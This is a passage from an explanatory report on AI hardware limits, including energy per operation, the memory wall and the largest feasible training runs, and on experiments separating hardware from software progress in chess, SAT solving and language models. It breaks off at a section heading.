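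Ordinary chips could close only a small part of that gap. Each operation involves many bits. Even a very economical 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time, and a 16-bit multiplier needs around 16 times as many. Random thermal motion would also disturb a bit held by so little energy, so storing one reliably takes 10 to 100 times more energy. A circuit that never erased information could in principle go below the bound, but no commercial processor works that way.

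### Where the energy goes

Wires account for much of the rest. Each time a wire changes from 0 to 1, the chip must charge it, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but making a wire thinner barely changes the energy it needs per centimetre. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed roughly constant from 2007 to 2022, while the total length of wiring on a chip grew to kilometres. They think wires now probably use more energy than transistors.

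Fetching data from another chip is worse. In their table of typical costs, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory chip, takes about 5. A 16-bit number from DRAM therefore costs 80 picojoules, some 500 times as much as using it once. The computer scientist John Hennessy, in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, shows figures from 2016 in which a DRAM access costs 1,200 to 2,400 times as much as a 16-bit multiplication. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do whatever a person can.)

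The H100 as a whole uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at top speed, so on these figures arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of its energy. The Landauer bound is the minimum energy needed to erase bits, but AI chips spend most of their energy moving bits, so the bound is a poor guide to how much more efficient a real chip could get.

### Two estimates of the room left

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of 21 features that might explain a GPU's speed, the model uses two, the size of its transistors and the number of its cores (units that calculate in parallel). It extends the historical trend in each until it reaches a limit. Transistor size has a range of possible limits, none below 0.7 nanometres, which is only a few atoms. The number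 of cores is limited by the smallest number of transistors that a core seems to need. In 1,000 simulated futures, transistors typically stopped shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing around 2033. GPU speed stopped improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

It is too early to test the dates, but recent gaming cards are consistent with a plateau. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 of January 2025 does about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, just inside the predicted range. It is 27% faster than the RTX 4090 of 2022, which uses the same generation of transistors, but it draws 575 watts instead of 450, so it does no more work per watt.

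The model leaves out tensor cores, though, and AI developers buy chips for the speed of these circuits, which multiply blocks of numbers, usually at low precision. Without them the H100 does about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and with them it does 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers. Its 2024 successor, the B200, raised the 32-bit figure by less than a fifth but more than doubled the 16-bit figure, mainly by joining two large chips together. The model assumes a single flat chip.

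The model's limit on size may also come too early. It measures transistors by the name of their manufacturing generation, and a name such as "3 nm" does not describe the whole transistor. Ho and colleagues give the distance between neighbouring gates in that generation as 48 nanometres. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the names had followed the transistor's smallest dimension fairly closely, but other dimensions could keep shrinking after that one stops. However, in the industry's 2022 roadmap, the distance between gates falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

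Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how many operations a joule could ever pay for in CMOS, the type of digital circuit in nearly all processors. They added the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues gave each term a range. For example, a switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, and the voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. At the middle of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so one joule is enough for about 10¹⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges, which gave a typical value of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The energy needed for a multiplication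 rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100, which was released two years earlier. This almost exactly matches the historical rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a doubling every 2.7 years. If that rate continued, efficiency would reach their central estimate in the early 2040s.

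The estimate counts only short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out moving data to and from DRAM, so an actual AI chip would stop improving sooner unless its designers also reduced the energy needed to access memory. On the other hand, electricity is still a small part of the cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. Even if efficiency never improved again, cheaper manufacturing could cut the price of the chip tenfold, and the total cost more than fivefold, before electricity became most of the total.

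### The memory wall

Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed for years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the H100's top speed as 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. The H100 must therefore do about 600 operations with each byte it fetches from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

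A chatbot answering one person falls far short of that. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which is too much for the small, fast memory on the processor itself. The chip uses every parameter once to produce each token, so it has to read all 70 gigabytes from HBM. At 3,350 gigabytes per second, this takes 21 milliseconds. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and these 140 billion operations take only 0.07 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory. It has to read all the parameters again for the next token, because each token depends on the one before.

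An operator can use the waiting time by serving many people at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everybody's next token, so the reading takes no longer while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. If the chip does both at the same time, the slower one sets the pace:

| Users at once | Reading the parameters | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
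|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 21 ms | 2.1 ms | 48 | 1,400 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 |
| 3,000 | 21 ms | 210 ms | 5 | 14,300 |

Up to about 300 users, each additional user adds almost no processing time. But a single user gets only 48 tokens a second, no matter how much arithmetic the chip can do.

In practice, one chip cannot hold 300 conversations. Each conversation needs its own key-value cache, a record of the text so far. In Meta's Llama 3 model of this size, the cache takes about 0.16 megabytes per token at one byte per number, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens needs two-thirds of a gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters take up 70. About 15 conversations fill the rest, and the arithmetic units are busy less than 5% of the time.

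Operators therefore spread a model over many chips, which leaves each with fewer parameters to read and more space for conversations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used at least 320 GPUs to produce answers with its V3 model, according to the model's technical report, as quoted by a commenter on the forum thread *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. The chips must exchange many small messages for every token, and Ma and Patterson point out that the delay on each message matters more than how much data the network can carry.

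Processing a user's question puts less strain on memory than writing the answer, because the whole question is available from the start. The chip can work on all its tokens together and use each parameter many times per reading. Training also reuses parameters this way, because developers process millions of tokens at a time. The memory wall therefore raises the cost of using AI more than the cost of creating it. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, call the cost of running language models a crisis and expect it to get worse. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, work with longer documents, and contain many specialised sub-networks that all take up memory even though the model uses only a few at a time.

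High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DRAM roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, before the shortage of 2026 made all memory more expensive. DRAM capacity is also growing more slowly. Capacity per chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, counted from 2014, will have taken more than ten. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by keeping everything in fast memory on the processor, but language models became too large for it, and both companies later had to add DRAM.

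Ma and Patterson suggest four remedies. First, engineers could stack flash memory, the kind in phones, the way they now stack DRAM. Such a stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 at about the same bandwidth. Flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, but a model's parameters don't change while it serves users. The second remedy is to put small processors next to the memory, which gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. The third is to stack memory directly on processors, which makes cooling harder. The fourth is a network with shorter delays.

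All four rearrange flash, DRAM and ordinary transistors. They would take years of engineering and perhaps new materials for joining and cooling the layers, but none depends on a new kind of switch or memory cell. The memory wall is the best physical evidence that hardware holds AI back today, but it is weaker evidence that progress depends on new kinds of devices.

### How large a training run can get

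Training has its own problem with moving data, because processors exchange much more data with one another than they read from the training text. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling AI hardware, puts the rate needed to read the text below one megabyte a second.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps, each a multiplication followed by an addition, and moves 3n² numbers in or out of memory, which gives n ÷ 3 steps per number moved. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, an H100 needs about 299 steps per byte to avoid waiting for data, so with 8-bit numbers n must be about 900 or more. When a developer divides the same job among more chips, each gets a smaller piece, and eventually the pieces become so small that the chips mostly wait for data.

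Larger batches of text would help up to a point. Developers adjust the model's parameters once per batch, so a larger batch gives each chip more to do before the next adjustment. Beyond the "critical batch size", more text only refines an adjustment that was already good enough, and the extra work is wasted.

Adding chips can speed up training only to a certain point, because the adjustments to the model must happen one after another, and so must the calculations in its successive layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with 100 blocks, each containing two matrix multiplications. Data pass forwards through the blocks and corrections pass back, making 400 sequential steps. They allow 9 microseconds per step for starting the calculation and exchanging the results. One adjustment then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about two billion adjustments. If each adjustment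 uses 4 million tokens, the model trains on 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the whole run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Efficiency would fall well before that, starting in the simulations at about 10²⁸ FLOP with ordinary connections between machines, or about 10³⁰ with the fastest available. The largest training run as of late 2024 used about a hundredth of the lower figure. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach 10²⁸ around 2027 and the final wall around 2031. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects.

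Money and electricity look like nearer obstacles. A three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1.4 million B200s working at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, and they would draw 1.4 gigawatts before cooling. A run of 10³¹ FLOP in the same time would need 1.4 billion B200s and about 40% of the electricity the world now generates. The final limit would become relevant only if chips became much more efficient.

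Better devices would not raise that limit much either. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that the delays could fall more than tenfold with anything like present technology. The maximum run grows with the square of the improvement, so a tenfold reduction would raise it a hundredfold. Larger gains would have to come from software, through new training methods, such as ones that make good use of bigger batches, or through models with fewer, wider layers. With optimistic assumptions about both, efficient runs could be about a thousand times larger.

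### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, who works on making AI models run efficiently, draws a much stronger conclusion from the difficulty of moving data. His argument begins from the premise that computation is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the resources needed to move data still rise steeply with distance. He says it would be easy to put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) of computing power on one chip, but impossible to keep it supplied with data. This part of his argument agrees with the evidence on wires and memory.

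His next premise is that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Chips are a good example, since each doubling of density has needed more researchers than the last. For AI, he argues, better GPUs used to cancel out this growth in cost, so developers could pay roughly in proportion to what they gained.

He thinks that help has ended. In his view, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once: tensor cores, HBM, circuits for moving data, and number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. His point about the formats is well supported. Each halving roughly doubles the speed, but his research found that going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains, and there are few bits left to remove. The B200 also partly supports his view, since each of its two chips does only about 14% more 16-bit arithmetic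 than an H100.

Dettmers thinks there is still some room to improve the design of racks, the cabinets that hold dozens of connected chips, but expects it to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also believes the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is close to the best that physics allows. He concludes there are "one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further gains become physically infeasible.

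The essay's conclusion does not follow from physics alone. If each improvement costs several times as much as the last, developers will stop at some point, but when they stop depends on how much money and electricity they can get. This is a capacity constraint, although limits on chips make it worse. The claim in the essay's title also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He thinks robots will remain limited because data about the physical world are expensive to collect. That argument is separate from the one about chips, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

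Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU programming at Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity. For models in use, the figure is often below 10%. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the difference. He adds that existing models were trained on old hardware, so they are a poor guide to what clusters of 100,000 or more new GPUs will produce.

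He is right about the waste, but eliminating it would replace only about one year of growth in training compute. Going from 20% to 100% efficiency would be a one-time fivefold gain, and training compute has been growing by a factor of four to five every year. The figure for models in use has more to do with memory limits than with careless programming. As in the worked example, a chip can run out of memory for conversations while its arithmetic units are almost idle.

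Fu's claim about old hardware is more important because it implied that models would keep improving in 2026, and they did. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but by October 2026 the best models were still improving about as fast as in the previous two years. Dettmers's actual forecast runs until the end of 2027, so it has not yet failed. Better models alone would not refute it, because developers can improve models with better software or by spending more on chips of the same quality.

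Hardware also improved in 2026 in memory bandwidth, which concerned Dettmers most. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's Rubin processor with eight stacks of that year's new HBM, which gives a maximum of about 16 terabytes a second. The maximum is 10 for the previous generation and 4 for the H100, although the H100 actually runs at 3.35. Dettmers had allowed for better HBM, and the rising price of bandwidth supports his view that each gain costs more. But a fourfold increase in four years is hard to reconcile with his statement that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.

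Dettmers and Fu agree on more than their titles suggest. In the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said that AI's effects depend heavily on how widely people use it. Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU programs, which are among the hardest programming tasks he knows, and Dettmers urged listeners to use agents or be left behind.

### The brain as a proof of possibility

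The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what an H100 uses, so physics permits human-level intelligence on very little power. Whether silicon can achieve this depends on how much computing the brain does.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. The one he trusts most estimates how many operations a computer would need to model the signals between nerve cells in enough detail to do the same tasks as the brain, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and briefly considered how much information brain cells exchange.

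Carlsmith's remaining method uses the Landauer bound. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

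| FLOP/s assumed for the brain | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Compared with an H100 | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | About a third as efficient | One hundredth of one |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 35 times as efficient | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,500 times as efficient | 100 |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold gain in efficiency. That could be enough for ordinary silicon to match the brain one day on the middle figure, but probably not on the highest. An AI can still be worth running if it is far less efficient than a brain, because the electricity for 100 H100s costs about $7 an hour, less than most skilled workers earn. The cost would matter if an AI needed far more chips. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case in which controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs, whose electricity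 alone would cost about $700 an hour.

Memory and communication may be harder to match than arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, but warns that they often aren't. He cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Storing the connection strengths in H100 memory would take 125,000 chips, although an AI that performed as well as a brain might not need to store them all.

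Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The cluster of 10,000 A100s described earlier could do that in ten days. A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that human learning also takes little energy, estimating that the brain of a highly intelligent person uses at most 3 megawatt-hours while the person is being raised. That much electricity costs about $300.

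If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, developers would already have more than enough computing power to train it. But a child starts with brain structure and instincts that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, across vast numbers of animals, and a developer might have to repeat some of that work or find a substitute for it. Nobody knows how much, so estimates of the computing needed to train a human-level AI range far more widely than Carlsmith's figures for running one.

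## Experiments that separate hardware from software

Researchers can use physics to estimate how far chips might still improve, but not how much of AI's past improvement came from chips. Computers and programs usually get better together. Researchers can separate their effects by running a new program at an old computer's speed, or an old program on a new computer. This works best in chess and logic puzzles, where old programs still run and performance is easy to score. Large language models require too much computation to test this way, so the evidence on them comes from small experiments, statistics and extrapolation.

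### A modern chess program at 1994 speeds

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It was a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, but its software was simple by today's standards. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the forum author hippke, examines how small a computer could have matched that feat with modern software.

In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in a long match. hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, and limited how many positions it could examine during a game. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He then used old speed tests to convert the number of positions into MIPS, and MIPS into the year when ordinary computers reached that speed.

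At 2019 speeds, about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS, and below Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so with modern software a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. hippke thinks his computing estimates are off by less than 50%, a small error when the speeds differ by a factor of 1,500.

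The 486 is a clear case of hardware overhang. hippke estimates that better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The advantage was smaller on older computers, because no program can play well when it has time to examine only a few positions.

He also tested Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network. It reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish needed only half as much computing to reach that level. On fast machines neural networks can outplay programs like Stockfish 8, so the better method depends on how fast the computer is.

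### Old programs on new computers

Programmers write for the computers they have, so a modern program may beat an old one on a modern machine partly because nobody designed the old one to use so much speed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this difficulty in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021).

Christiano proposed comparing old and new programs on both old and new computers, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result. On the old computer, the experimenter finds how much less computing the new program needs to match the old one. On the new computer, the experimenter finds how much more computing the old program needs to match the new one. If the new program needed 100 times less and the old program needed 10,000 times more, software would have improved 100-fold at its original job, and the remaining factor of 100 would be adaptation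 to bigger computers.

hippke tried the new-computer half in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He first chose Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so he could not tell how far behind it was. He then used two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer.

Over those eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster at chess. That much extra speed gave the older version 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points in an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hippke credits hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress. This is probably too high, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so leave out the gain from faster computers. Adding the 189 points to each gap gives the total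 progress and reduces hardware's share to between 23 and 33%. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the result might differ in slower ones.

These tests don't show how much of the improvement was adaptation, because the old-speed and new-speed experiments cover different periods and programs. They may also attribute to software some gains that hardware produced. Christiano noted that modern chess programs contain knowledge that developers obtained by having large computers play huge numbers of games. Go is a more extreme case. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while hardly searching ahead, and older programs cannot match it even on large clusters. Testing the new program on an old computer would count this as a large software gain, even though nobody could have trained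 the network on that computer.

### The SAT time leap

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on old computers. A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs, among other things.

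The team collected three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. It ran all six on a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 Xeon computer, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved, with the worst and best solvers' results in brackets.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
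| New solvers | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

On average, new hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138. About half of the improvement required both, as expected if hardware and software are complements. The size of this extra gain depends on how many problems of each difficulty were in the set, so it might be smaller with another set.

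The results for individual solvers support Christiano's point about adaptation. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved more problems than any other program on the new computer but was the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of better hardware barely helped it.

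Some choices in the experiment made new hardware look less useful than it is. The team used only solvers that run on one processor core, because the old computer could not run parallel ones. It also left out the enormous problems in recent competitions, which the old computer could not have handled.

### Hardware's share in other fields

Katja Grace surveyed a wider range of problems in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI. Working mostly from published records, she estimated the total improvement and subtracted what faster computers should have contributed. Gains from algorithms were typically 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware typically accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total.

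Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the improvement in both games, and the split was similar in physics simulations. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a method used for planning and scheduling, had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Grace could not separate the effects of hardware and software on progress in factoring large numbers.

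Records like these are hard to interpret. In 2008 a Swedish chess association moved its tests to faster computers around the time a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead, so the top rating on its list jumped for two reasons. Grace also warned that people tend to write about algorithms that improved quickly. In SAT competitions, which fix the rules in advance, solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. AI Impacts cautions that nobody has updated her findings since 2013 and that machine learning has sped up.

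*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives hardware a larger role. It attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. It also finds that steady improvement in these fields took exponential growth in computing power.

Estimates of hardware's share therefore range from about a quarter to nearly all. They cover different fields and periods, but the idea of a share is also questionable. In the SAT experiment, half of the gain required both new hardware and new software, so any rule for dividing that half between them would be arbitrary.

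### Measuring software progress in language models

Researchers call the error in a language model's predictions its loss. To compare two training methods, they find how much compute each needs to reach the same loss:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed by the old method ÷ compute needed by the new method

If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the new method is five times as efficient. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

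*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used statistics on hundreds of published models to estimate how much better later models did with the same compute. It found a 2.8-fold gain per year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill has since argued that a model's compute and its measured efficiency tend to rise together, which biases the estimate. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold.

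Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose two yardsticks gave 4 and 20 times, estimates about 6 times a year overall, with a wide margin of error. An analysis from MIRI estimates 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's performance. A developer could match a two-year-old model with a ninth of its compute at 3 times a year, or with a 3,600th at 60 times a year.

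Part of this spread comes from measuring different things. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on text generated by stronger models. Other developers paid for the compute to build those models, so the speed of catching up is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

### Taking the Transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The team trained a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

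| Modern component | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 times |
| A better way of recording word order | 1.44 times |
| A better activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 times |
| A better schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05 times |

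The gains did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency but measured a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reverting components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

The researchers also compared Transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, the main design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still only about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain.

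To see whether the gain depended on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the avoidable part, they found

avoidable loss = constant × compute⁻ᵃ

where a is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's avoidable loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To achieve the same 19% cut, an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. A Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as steeply as the modern one, so the small refinements since then were worth about the same at every size tested.

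The other scale-dependent change was a new way of dividing compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for parameters. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. GPT-3, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, fits that advice. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla and found that developers should increase both equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. The loss from using the older rule grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer rule using published formulas and did not test it by experiment. They also don't know how many developers had followed the older rule.

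They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The percentages are based on logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two rows make up the 88% that depends on scale. "Everything else" includes a factor of two, taken from other papers, for mixture of experts, a design that builds models from specialised sub-networks. The earlier study's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

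The estimate extrapolates to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest experiments, which used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, and a cruder version of the test gave 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The 88% figure is therefore uncertain, but experiments directly support the finding that the Transformer gains more from scale.

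The experiments do not cover training data, and the analysis stops at 2023. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that most progress in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, now comes from data. Developers have also learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and one estimate equates the benefit to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Nobody knows whether these newer gains depend on scale as heavily as the earlier ones.

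Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute and about 1,700 times as efficient at 2023 levels. Only the amount of compute differs between the two comparisons. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress in algorithms since 2012 might improve efficiency 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law (a doubling every two years). But compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer, so hardware and ideas are complements.

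### What the innovations cost to discover

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers need to invent better methods. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose these models because their developers had described them in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for every model trained for the original paper and estimated the total speed of the researchers' hardware. The table shows some examples, with speed converted to the equivalent number of H100s.

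| Innovation | Operations used | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than a tenth of one |
| ZeRO (2019), which divides the memory needed for training among processors | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022), which does the same calculation with fewer trips to memory | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | 10²³ | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's multi-token prediction (2024) | 1.7 × 10²³ | Unknown |

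A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations. Most of these were new ways of organising the same arithmetic, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check the result. But they did need many processors at once to test whether the method worked on a cluster.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if a government had limited compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Researchers might still have found some of the excluded ones by using compute more carefully or running machines for longer. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

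His figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. They therefore understate how much compute researchers used, though not necessarily how much they needed. The catalogue also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have the largest computers.

### Whether the two results conflict

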